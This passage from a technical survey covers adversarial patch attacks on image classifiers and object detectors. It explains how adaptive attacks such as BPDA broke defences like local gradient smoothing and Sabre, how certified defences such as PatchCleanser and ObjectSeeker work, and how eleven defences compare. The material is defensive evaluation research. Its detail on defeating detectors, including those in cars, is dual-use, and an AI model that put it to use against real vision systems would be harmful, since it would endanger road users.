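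Chiang and colleagues used the true gradient of the darkening step. Choosing the blocks and applying the threshold have no useful gradient, but the darkening step gave the attack enough information. An attack that follows this gradient can produce patches with fewer sharp changes, which LGS lets through. Their attack also had an easier goal than Naseer and colleagues' BPDA test because any wrong label counted, not just a chosen one. That explains some of the difference between the two studies, but not the fall from 78% to 14% within Chiang and colleagues' study.

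On smaller images, LGS under the new attack was no better than no defence. A 5 by 5 pixel patch reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 photo classifier to 0.4% accuracy. LGS raised this to 22.1% against the old patches but only to 0.5% against the new ones. On handwritten digits with a 2 by 2 patch, accuracy was 80.1% without a defence and 60.7% with LGS under the new attack, so LGS made the classifier easier to fool. Digital watermarking kept 15.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 5 by 5 patch. Chiang and colleagues had to choose the defences' settings by trial and error, so better settings may exist for these datasets.

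The result led them to propose the first certified defence against patches, and *PatchCleanser* (2021) credits the failure of the two earlier methods with inspiring many more such defences. However, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still repeats the original claim about LGS, describing it as the most resistant to BPDA among defences against localised attacks.

### Gradient masking and how attackers get round it

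The 2020 attack followed a pattern that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had found in defences against faint changes. They examined nine defences from one leading conference whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

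They traced the masking to three causes, each of which needs a different response:

- **Steps with no usable gradient**, such as rounding. The attacker replaces the gradient of that step using BPDA.
- **Randomness**, such as resizing each image by a random amount. The attacker averages over many random draws, as in expectation over transformations.
- **Very long calculations**, in which a defence repeatedly processes its own output. The gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control, and the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

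BPDA can replace the real step in the backward pass with any smooth function close to it, not just the identity. Using that function in the forward pass as well worked much less well or not at all, because the attack then optimises against a different model from the one it has to fool.

*Thermometer encoding*, one of the seven defences, shows how to choose a stand-in. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$. A small change to the pixel usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used

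$$\hat\tau(x)_k=\min\big(\max(x-k/10,\,0),\,1\big)$$

on the backward pass. For 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding these up recovers the original code (the paper has them rounded down, which would give only zeros). The first six entries now have a slope of 1, which tells the attacker which way to move the pixel.

Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its inventors' own attack, but 0% under BPDA. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% under the inventors' attack and 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model weaker.

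A bad stand-in can also hide a weakness, as it did with LGS and with Sabre, a defence that filters noise from images and that a leading security conference accepted in 2024. Sabre's inventors described it as fully differentiable, but their test code applied BPDA to the filter, with the identity as the stand-in. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) removed BPDA by changing one line, and accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The inventors then added a rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way. Carlini applied BPDA to that step, and the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. Two further versions of Sabre failed within weeks.

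### Why each defence needs its own attack

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried an adaptive attack on it. Using existing techniques, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that thirteen recent defences were all substantially less robust than claimed, though nearly all had passed such a test. The defenders had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

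One of the thirteen defences adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the class scores shift unusually. It catches PGD because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident. It also catches attacks that look for the smallest change, because their images lie so close to another class that noise tips them over. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary photograph $x_t$ of another class and made the attacked image $x'$ produce the same scores:

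$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the list of class scores. The defence's inventors had reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It detected 17% of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

A second defence trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Its inventors tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, even if the classifier hadn't predicted that class. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time, made the classifier predict it, and raised only that class's detector score. This lowered accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. Tramèr and colleagues had first thought the defence would hold, since its inventors seemed to have done everything right.

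Neither attack would be much use against LGS, which has no detector to fool. Tramèr and colleagues argue that someone can build a weak defence to stop any given attack, so surviving a list of known attacks proves little. They also doubt that a tool can automate this testing. AutoAttack had been run on four of the defences they studied, and on two of them it only partly succeeded, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

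Their general approach, applied to a patch defence, looks like this:

1. **Write the defence and the model as one function**, and find the part that stops existing patches. In LGS, it is the darkening step.
2. **Get a useful gradient through that part.** Use the true one if it exists, a close stand-in if it doesn't, and an average if the step is random.
3. **Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success.** The loss in the original test of the class detectors failed here.
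4. **Start with plain gradient steps** and add something only to fix a failure that has been diagnosed. Every extra term is another possible source of error.
5. **Measure the result on the real defence**, with every stand-in removed.

### Signs of a weak evaluation

A reader can sometimes tell from the published numbers alone that an attack was too weak. Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expands them into a longer checklist. The table pairs some of the signs with cases that Athalye and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues, and Carlini describe. The percentages are accuracy.

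| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Case |
|---|---|---|
| One step works better than many | More steps should find a stronger attack | Sabre on speech: 91.2% after one step of FGSM, 95.7% after 20 steps of PGD |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker can ignore the gradients | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training: 67% under transfer, 80% under the white-box attack |
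| Random changes succeed where gradients fail | Gradients should guide the search | A generative classifier of digits: below 50% after a few thousand random tries, although PGD had done little |
| Accuracy stays high at an extreme limit | At $\varepsilon=0.5$, every image can become plain grey | Sabre: about 93% |
| Accuracy rises under attack | The attacker could leave the input alone | Sabre on speech: 83.6% without an attack, 95.7% with PGD |

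Sabre's inventors replied that their filter gets stronger as noise increases, which could explain the last row. But the test is still flawed, because an attacker would add less noise.

Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass their whole checklist and still be useless. The original results for LGS contain none of the contradictions in the table, and its weakness appeared only under a new attack. A reader learns more by checking whether the evaluators tried to beat the particular defence and explained why their attempts failed.

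### Would a real attacker know the defence?

Some defenders object that an attacker with full knowledge is unrealistic. Hayes kept the thresholds of the digital watermarking defence secret and compared them to a cryptographic key. The Sabre paper treated attacks designed specifically against Sabre as out of scope. The objection has some support in practice, since someone walking past a police camera seldom knows which model it runs, and attacks built on public detectors mostly failed on commercial cars.

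Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. They allow a defence to have a secret as long as the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A random number drawn afresh for each image meets both conditions. Hayes's thresholds fail the second, because the attacker in Hayes's test estimated them by trial and error. Athalye and colleagues would let a defender keep the model's weights secret, but think the attacker in a convincing threat model must at least know the architecture and training method and be able to query the model. The assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works is now standard for language models too, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adopts it so that a test measures the defence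 and not the attacker's limitations.

Full knowledge is also useful for measuring safety when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search is much more likely to find it.

The objection is a reasonable prediction about most attackers today, but a defence that relies on it has little lasting protection. Naseer and colleagues published the formula, block size and threshold for LGS, as researchers should, and anyone could have written the 2020 attack from that description. A defender can still make the narrower claim that a method stops existing patches, but should state that limit openly. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that LGS raises detectors' average precision against fixed patches, but that adaptive attacks substantially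 bypass existing defences. Carlini estimates that hundreds of published defences already meet the narrower standard of stopping existing attacks.

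## ObjectSeeker: a defence with a proof, and the proof's limits

After breaking local gradient smoothing, Chiang and colleagues proposed a *certified defence*, which comes with a mathematical proof. For a detector, such a proof covers one object in one photograph. It guarantees that the detector still reports that object whatever pattern an attacker puts in a square patch covering 1% of the image, and wherever the patch goes.

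The proof holds for an attacker who knows the whole defence, because it makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses the pixels. Testing with attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness. *Certified recall*, the share of real objects that have a certificate, is a lower limit:

$$\text{certified recall}\;\le\;\text{recall under the best possible attack}\;\le\;\text{recall under any attack tried}$$

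An object without a certificate isn't necessarily at risk. There may be no patch that hides it, but the method can't prove that.

### Certificates for classifiers

The first method, from Chiang and colleagues, calculates *interval bounds*. For each patch position, it lets every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1 and works out the lowest and highest values each number in the network could reach. Suppose part of a network computes $0.5a-0.8b+0.3c$, where pixel $a$ is outside the patch at 0.6 and pixels $b$ and $c$ are inside it. The result must lie between −0.5 and 0.6. The next layer computes new ranges from these. The image has a certificate if, for every patch position, the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

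The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation lets every number take its worst value at once, even if no single patch could cause that. The network therefore needs special training to keep the ranges narrow. According to *PatchCleanser*, this training takes so much computation that the method works only with small networks and low-resolution images.

*De-randomised smoothing*, which Levine and Feizi also introduced in 2020, replaces the ranges with a vote. The classifier labels one narrow band of the image at a time. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and a 25-pixel band starts at each column, wrapping round at the edge, which gives 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps $32+25-1=56$ of the bands. Each vote it changes can move from the right class to a rival, cutting the lead by two, so the image has a certificate if the right class leads by more than 112 votes.

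In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues instead limited the patch's influence inside the network. They used networks with small *receptive fields*, so each feature depends on only a small window of the image. If the windows are 17 pixels wide and start every 8 pixels, a 32-pixel-wide patch touches at most six in each direction, or 36 of 676 windows. The defence then masks the cluster of features that contributes most to a class, in case a patch caused that contribution.

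Both methods lose some accuracy, because a classifier that looks through small windows recognises less. The table shows accuracy in percent for a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph or 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 photograph. "Certified" is the share of test images that the defence provably classifies correctly.

| Defence | ImageNet, no patch | ImageNet, certified | CIFAR-10, no patch | CIFAR-10, certified |
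|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | not feasible | not feasible | 47.8 | 30.8 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4 | 14.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 83.9 | 47.3 |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 | 98.7 | 89.1 |

PatchCleanser, from 2021, certifies a larger share of ImageNet photographs than the older methods classify correctly when no patch is present. Part of the gain comes from the classifier, since PatchCleanser works with any model and the figures in the table are for a vision transformer that scores 84.8% on ImageNet without a defence.

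### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, before classifying it. The defender chooses the masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is. For a patch up to 32 pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough if neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart. This spacing works because a patch that extends past the right edge of one mask must start at least 33 pixels from that mask's left edge, and the next mask has already begun there.

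One of the 36 masked images is therefore free of the attacker's pixels, but which one is not known in advance.

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all 36 results agree, return their label.
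3. If no mask passes step 2, return the majority label from step 1.

A clean image is certified if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. There are 666 different pairs, so a computer can check them all.

The proof relies on the fact that if a mask covers the attacker's patch, the attacked image and the clean image are identical under that mask.

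- **The defence stops at step 1.** One of the masks covers the patch, so its label is right. All the labels agree, so the label returned is right.
- **The defence stops at step 2.** The first mask may have missed the patch, but one of the second masks covers it, and that pair gives the right label. Since all 36 results agree, they are all right.
- **The defence reaches step 3.** Suppose the majority label were wrong. The mask that covers the patch gave the right label in step 1, so it differed from the majority and went through step 2. With the patch already covered, all 36 results there were right, and the defence would have stopped. It didn't, so the majority label is right.

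*CrossCert* (2024) calls this kind of guarantee *certified recovery*, because the defence returns the right label. *Certified detection*, which is easier to prove, guarantees only a warning when a patch has changed the label. Minority Reports, a masking defence that certifies detection, reached 74.3% on ImageNet in *PatchCleanser*, but an attacker can make it raise the alarm every time, which would make it useless in a driverless car.

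PatchCleanser chooses its masks for an assumed patch size, and if the real patch is larger, the proof no longer applies. Allowing for more kinds of patch also lowers certified accuracy. On 500 ImageNet photographs, it was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the image and 49.8% for any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for one square covering 2% and 45.8% for two squares covering 1% each.

### DetectorGuard

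A detector is harder to certify than a classifier because it returns a list of boxes of unknown length. A mask may hide part of an object, so the detector draws a smaller box or none, and the defence can't simply compare labels.

*DetectorGuard*, from 2021, bases its guarantee on a certified classifier, which it runs over the image to estimate where there are objects. It then compares the result with the detector's boxes. If the classifier finds an object with no matching box, DetectorGuard treats it as hidden by a patch and raises an alert. The certificate guarantees that either the detector reports the object or the system raises an alert. It doesn't cover the class label, so the detector could report a person as a dog without triggering an alert.

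The certified classifier was the weak point because its mistakes caused false alerts on 5.2% of clean photographs in one test on VOC, a standard collection with 20 kinds of object. Xiang and colleagues designed ObjectSeeker to work without the classifier or the alerts.

### How ObjectSeeker works

ObjectSeeker uses an ordinary detector and needs no special training. It also runs without being given the patch's size, shape or position.

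1. **Mask.** Draw $k$ evenly spaced vertical lines and $k$ horizontal lines across the image. For each line, blank out everything on one side, then everything on the other. The default is $k=30$, which gives 120 masked images.
2. **Detect.** Run the detector on each masked image and on the original. The results are *masked boxes* and *base boxes*.
3. **Filter.** Delete a masked box if more than a share $\tau$ of its area lies inside a base box of the same class. The default is $\tau=0.6$.
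4. **Merge.** Group the remaining masked boxes that largely overlap, and replace each group with one box that covers it.
5. **Report** the base boxes and the merged boxes together.

On a clean photograph, the detector usually finds the object in the original image, so step 3 removes the partial boxes and the output hardly changes. If a patch hides the object in the original image, there is no base box for it, so step 3 keeps the partial boxes and they reach the output. Without steps 3 and 4, the system would report the same object many times, and precision would be very low.

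Step 3 uses *intersection over area* (IoA) instead of IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoA}(b_m,b_b)=\frac{|b_m\cap b_b|}{|b_m|}$$

where $b_m$ is the masked box and $b_b$ the base box. If the masked box shows only a person's legs and the base box the whole person, their IoU may be below 0.5, but the IoA is close to 1, so the filter recognises the duplicate.

The filter gives the attacker an opening. A patch can't affect a masked image in which a mask covers it, but it can affect the original. An attacker could create a false base box there to delete a good masked box. The certificate has to rule this out, and it does so by measuring how much of the object the false box would have to cover. To delete $b_m$, a base box must cover more than $\tau|b_m|$ of its area. At most $|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|$ of that, the part of $b_m$ outside the true box $b_{gt}$, can miss the object. So

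$$\mathrm{IoA}(b_{gt},b_b)>\frac{\tau|b_m|-|b_m\setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|}$$

If the right-hand side is at least zero, the false box covers part of the object and has the right class, so it counts as a detection. Merging only makes boxes larger, so it can't undo this.

An object is therefore certified against a given patch position if some mask covers the whole patch and the detector, run on that masked image, produces a box for which the right-hand side exceeds a threshold $T$. The object is fully certified if this holds for every position in the threat model. With $T=0$, the condition means that less than 60% of the masked box lies outside the object.

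### One person and one patch

In an invented example, an image is 620 by 620 pixels, with lines every 20 pixels. A person occupies the box from $x=200$ to 300 and from $y=150$ to 450, with $y$ measured down from the top. The attacker puts a patch of 62 by 62 pixels, exactly 1% of the image, on the person's chest, with its top left corner at $x=220$, $y=210$.

Many of the 120 masks cover this patch. On each side, the one whose line is nearest the patch leaves the most of the person visible.

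| Side masked | Line | What remains of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Left | $x=300$ | nothing |
| Right | $x=220$ | a strip 20 pixels wide |
| Top | $y=280$ | the lower 170 pixels |
| Bottom | $y=200$ | the upper 50 pixels |

Suppose that with the top masked, the detector recognises a person from the hips and legs and draws a box from $x=195$ to 305 and from $y=280$ to 455. The box has an area of 19,250 pixels, of which 17,000 are on the person and 2,250 are not. The person's true box has an area of 30,000, so the bound is

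$$\frac{0.6\times 19{,}250-2{,}250}{30{,}000}=0.31$$

Whatever is printed on the patch, ObjectSeeker's output will contain a "person" box that covers at least 31% of this person.

That covers one position out of 312,481. The computer has to check the rest, but it can reuse the same 120 sets of boxes, because a mask that covers the patch leaves only clean pixels. If a low wall hides all but the person's head and chest, a patch on the chest might leave the detector with too little to recognise. The person would then have no certificate, even if every other position were safe.

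### How many objects have a certificate

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker with two detectors, YOLOR and a version of Mask R-CNN built on a transformer called Swin. The test images came from VOC, COCO and KITTI, a set of images taken from a car. The patch was a single square covering 1% of the image. A "far" patch was more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object, an "over" patch overlapped the object's box, and a "close" patch was in between.

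The confidence threshold in each test was set so that the detector found 80% of the objects in clean images, or 60% on COCO. All figures are percentages, and AP is AP@0.5 on clean images.

| Dataset and detector | AP, undefended | AP, ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 55.2 | 22.5 |
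| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| KITTI, YOLOR | 93.2 | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |
| KITTI, Swin | 89.5 | 89.4 | 68.8 | 43.7 | 10.5 |

ObjectSeeker lowers AP on clean images by at most 1.4 points. It certifies far more objects than DetectorGuard, which certified 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0% on VOC with YOLOR, and only 0.7% for over patches on KITTI.

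The last column matters most for the attacks described so far, since the attacker usually wears the patch or sticks it on the target. Certified recall for a patch at any position is the same as for an over patch, because an over patch is the hardest case. On the driving images, a detector that normally finds 80% of road users is guaranteed to find only about 10% under attack. Some of this gap is unavoidable. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch, so an attacker can often cover them completely.

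The certificate also requires less overlap with the object than a normal detection does. The table uses $T=0$, so a box that touches any part of the object is enough. An ordinary detection needs an IoU of 0.5, which is why the figure for far patches on KITTI can exceed 80%. Xiang and colleagues suggest that $T=0$ may be good enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, but that a robot steering around large obstacles might need more. Averaged over all values of $T$ from 0 to 1, certified recall for YOLOR on VOC falls to 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close patches and 4.35% for over patches.

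Even with a high $T$, the output can be useless, because a "person" box around the entire image covers 100% of every person in it. Xiang and colleagues made a second version that certifies an IoU above 0.5, which rules out such boxes. With YOLOR it certified 48.3% of objects on VOC and 37.8% on COCO, but only against far patches.

### The cost in detector runs

With $k=30$, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. Using fewer lines is faster but leaves less of the object visible beside the patch. With $k=10$, or 41 runs, a 1,280-pixel image took 771 milliseconds on one GPU and 117 on eight. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels cut the time to 40 milliseconds, enough for 25 frames per second, and certified recall barely changed (58.4% against 58.8%). At 320 pixels, recall fell to 41.2%.

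Eight processors for one camera is a lot for a car. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames, or using the defence on recorded video, where speed matters less. DetectorGuard only roughly doubles the running time, and it certifies more objects than ObjectSeeker when the available compute is less than about 20 times what the plain detector uses.

### Patterns the proof doesn't cover

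Zheng and colleagues describe certified defences as limited by a preset size and number of patches. ObjectSeeker needs the size only for its certificate and runs the same way against any patch. Its certified recall for far and close patches hardly changes as the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image. However, the proof still requires a specified patch size, and Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a system against an attacker without limits.

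The number of patches is a stricter limit. If one patch is on a person's left and another on the right, any single mask that covers both also covers the person. Xiang and colleagues tried combining masks in pairs, which with 40 masks gives up to 820 masked images. Against two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall on 200 VOC images was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close ones and 5.1% for over patches. These aren't full certificates, because there were too many pairs of positions to check. The researchers tested only one in 2,500, and an untested pair could still hide an object.

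Several attacks from earlier sections are outside the proof or nearly so. The ground strips that Woo and Lee laid around a car are three patches. A car wrap leaves only the wheels and windows uncovered, and a mask that covers the whole pattern hides those too. The proof also doesn't cover appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker probably makes them easier, because a false box from any of the 121 images can reach the output. That would be a serious drawback in cars like those Wang and colleagues tested, three of which stored a sign after one short detection. Xiang and colleagues suggest running a classifier on every reported box to remove false ones, but that step would not be certified.

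Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues attacked ObjectSeeker from outside its threat model by filling the whole scene with an adversarial texture. They presented the attack in *Adversarial Background*, a poster at the 2025 vehicle security conference VehicleSec. ObjectSeeker blanks out one side of the image at a time, but the other side still contains the texture, so no masked image is clean. In simulation, the texture cut YOLOv5's recall for people by 43 percentage points without a defence and by 35 points with ObjectSeeker. In a physical test with a 70-inch monitor, it prevented detection in 70% of video frames. *Attack Anything* (2024) had already shown that a background pattern could fool many models, both digitally and physically.

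The result doesn't contradict the proof, which never covered such a pattern, but it shows that little protection remains outside the proof's scope (8 points out of 43). The attack is harder to carry out than wearing a patch, because the attacker has to control most of what the camera sees around the victim. That would be difficult on a public road, although several large posters might have a similar effect.

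PatchCleanser expresses the hope that certificates will help end the arms race between attackers and defenders. Supporters of certification can argue that only a proof survives attacks nobody has invented yet, and within the threat model they are right. The 18% of VOC objects that ObjectSeeker certified in 2022 are still safe from any single 1% patch, including one designed by a much better optimiser, whereas local gradient smoothing held only until someone wrote an attack for it. The operator also knows from the threat model which attacks might succeed. But attackers don't have to stay within that model, and an operator who needs to detect 80% of pedestrians under attack can't rely on a proof that covers 10%. Protection beyond the proof depends on how well the defence performs against real patches, which Zheng and colleagues measured for several kinds of defence.

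Checking whether the proof covers a person requires the clean image and the person's true bounding box, so it can't be done for a camera in use. Certified recall estimates how often the proof will hold on the street, if the scenes there resemble the test images. The proof also assumes that a patch changes no pixels outside its own area, but a bright sign can alter a camera's exposure across the whole picture.

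### Certified defences in 2025 and 2026

Most recent progress has been on classifiers. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one, using masks that cover every possible patch position several times. They report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's, but leave patches of unknown size to future work. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certificates to classifiers that list everything in a photograph, by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. These classifiers are closer to detectors, but they don't locate the objects they list.

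*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended certified warnings to images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. *MRCert* (2026) is about certifying images after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

ObjectSeeker doesn't seem to have a certified successor for detectors, and Onoda and colleagues still called it the state of the art in 2025. Most other guarantees for detectors concern faint changes across the image. *LipSSD* (2026) describes median smoothing, a method from 2020 that covers both boxes and classes when the total change is small. It also notes that formal verification, which calculates guaranteed bounds on a network's output, doesn't yet work on large detectors. For example, the YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*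 (2025) uses a much reduced YOLOv2 on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) certifies practical YOLO models by settling for a weaker guarantee, a probability that the object stays detected under random small changes to the image. The method estimates how far such changes move the model's outputs, then verifies that non-maximum suppression still keeps the object. This is useful for camera noise but doesn't cover patch attacks, because a patch isn't a small change and an attacker searches for the rare change that works.

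## Eleven defences compared: finding patches and removing them

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues tested eleven defences on the same set of patches. Two of them, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, are certified, and the other nine are empirical, supported only by tests. The researchers ran eight attacks against each of 11 detectors and added six patches from five more attacks, making 94 types of patch. They pasted each type into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, usually with a copy on every person, giving 94,000 images. The attacks had white-box access to the detectors, but the main tests included no patches designed to beat a defence.

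The empirical defences all find the patch, cover it, and run the detector on the rest of the picture. One is local gradient smoothing (LGS), which Chiang and colleagues broke in 2020. Most newer patches are already fairly smooth, so Zheng and colleagues chose to cover the areas that LGS flagged rather than smooth them.

### Learning what patches look like

SAC ("segment and complete") works in two stages. The first uses a *segmenter*, a network that labels each pixel as patch or background. In *Segment and Complete*, Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained the segmenter on 55,000 attacked images, then also on patches they made with PGD to fool it.

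The second stage fills gaps in the segmenter's mask. If the patch is a square of $s$ by $s$ pixels, SAC covers every square of that size that satisfies

$$\frac{d_H(\hat M,\,M_{i,j})}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

where $\hat M$ is the segmenter's mask, $M_{i,j}$ is the square with its top left corner at $(i,j)$, and $d_H$ counts the pixels on which the two disagree. Suppose the patch is 10 by 10 pixels, and the segmenter finds 85 of its pixels and wrongly marks three outside it. The two masks disagree on 18 pixels, or 18%. With $\gamma=0.2$, the real patch is one of the squares that SAC covers, so no part of it remains visible. The guarantee is useless if the segmenter misses the patch entirely, because the disagreement is then 100%.

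Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to the YOLOv2 detector. NAPGuard is a separate detector that draws boxes around patches. Changes to how it is trained and used should help it recognise natural-looking ones.

How well these methods work depends on the patches in their training data. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that SAC located every *DPatch* pattern, which resembles the noise SAC was trained on. But for five of six natural-looking designs, it located at most 1.3% of the patches.

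### Learning what ordinary images look like

To avoid that dependence, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, trained NutNet without any adversarial patches. NutNet is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It has only about 5,000 parameters, compared with over a million for SAC's segmenter. It processes an image as follows.

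1. Split the image into small blocks. An image of 416 by 416 pixels gives 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13.
2. Rebuild each block and measure how far the result is from the original.
3. Select every block whose average error exceeds a threshold $\kappa_1$.
4. Within the selected blocks, paint a pixel grey if its own error exceeds a second threshold $\kappa_2$.

An autoencoder trained only on clean photographs would learn to copy anything, including a patch. Lin and colleagues therefore pasted random noise over blocks of the training images and trained NutNet to return noise for those blocks. The trained network rebuilds ordinary scenery well but unfamiliar patterns badly.

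DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which can add noise to a picture and then remove it, to locate a patch and redraw that region. It locates the patch by comparing denoised versions of the picture and looking for the region where they differ most. Text prompts guide both steps. DIFFender locates the patch first because adding and removing noise isn't enough to clean it up. In examples from *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), the patch remained when the model added little noise, and the rest of the scene became badly distorted when it added a lot.

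### Measuring entropy, activity and context

Jedi looks for regions with high *entropy*, a measure of how varied the pixels are:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels with brightness $v$. A plain grey region has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common brightness levels has 4. Patches tend to have high entropy, but complex backgrounds can too. Jedi then uses an autoencoder to turn the high-entropy fragments into a complete patch shape.

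Zmask looks for unusually active features inside a network. If a feature has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on normal images, its score at activity $a$ is $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$. For example, a feature with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 8 when its activity reaches 6.0. Zmask then covers the part of the image that causes the high scores.

PAD needs no training, and Jing and colleagues based it on two clues. The first is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures this using *mutual information*, the amount that one window of the image reveals about its neighbour:

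$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If each pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the mutual information between two windows is 1 bit when corresponding pixels always agree and 0 when they are unrelated. PAD's second clue is image quality. It recompresses the picture and measures how much each area changes, because a pasted patch often has a different compression history from the surrounding photograph.

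PAD averages the two resulting heat maps and selects the hottest 20% of the image. It then runs the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines every object in a picture. If more than half of an outlined area falls within the selected 20%, PAD paints that area black.

PAD's published formulas don't match the first clue. A patch unrelated to its surroundings should have low mutual information with them, but the heat map is the mutual information itself, and the next step keeps the highest values. The code may reverse the map. If it doesn't, PAD partly detects busy texture, because mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either window and so is always low in plain areas.

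### Results against fixed patches

The table shows the AP@0.5 for people. The attack columns give the average over all attacks and detectors, and the result for the worst pairing of attack and detector. The clean-image figures and the descriptions of the methods come from Zheng and colleagues' supplement.

| Defence | AP under attack, average | AP under attack, lowest | AP on clean images | Time per image |
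|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 459 ms |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 832 ms |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 62 ms |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 44 ms |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 417 ms |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12.2 s |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard have nearly the same score, but PAD is over 400 times slower than NutNet and too slow for live video. DIFFender's score may be too low, because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it. *AntiStyler*, a newer defence that masks pixels with a "random" style, lists slow processing and worse performance on clean images as the two main weaknesses of earlier methods.

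Zheng and colleagues give an undefended average of 30.74, which doesn't appear to cover the same patches as the defended averages. Even DIFFender's average is about 25 points higher, but a difference in patches may account for some of that gap. The next table shows AP for five of the eight attacks that ran on every detector.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
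| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 80.2 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
| Average | 51.9 | 61.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

The defended averages here are close to those in the first table, but the undefended average is 51.9, compared with 30.74 there. Even if the other three attacks had cut AP to zero, the average over all eight would be 32.4, so the 30.74 may come from only the strongest patches. On these five attacks, NutNet and PAD raise average AP by about 25 points, SAC by 9 and DIFFender by 8.

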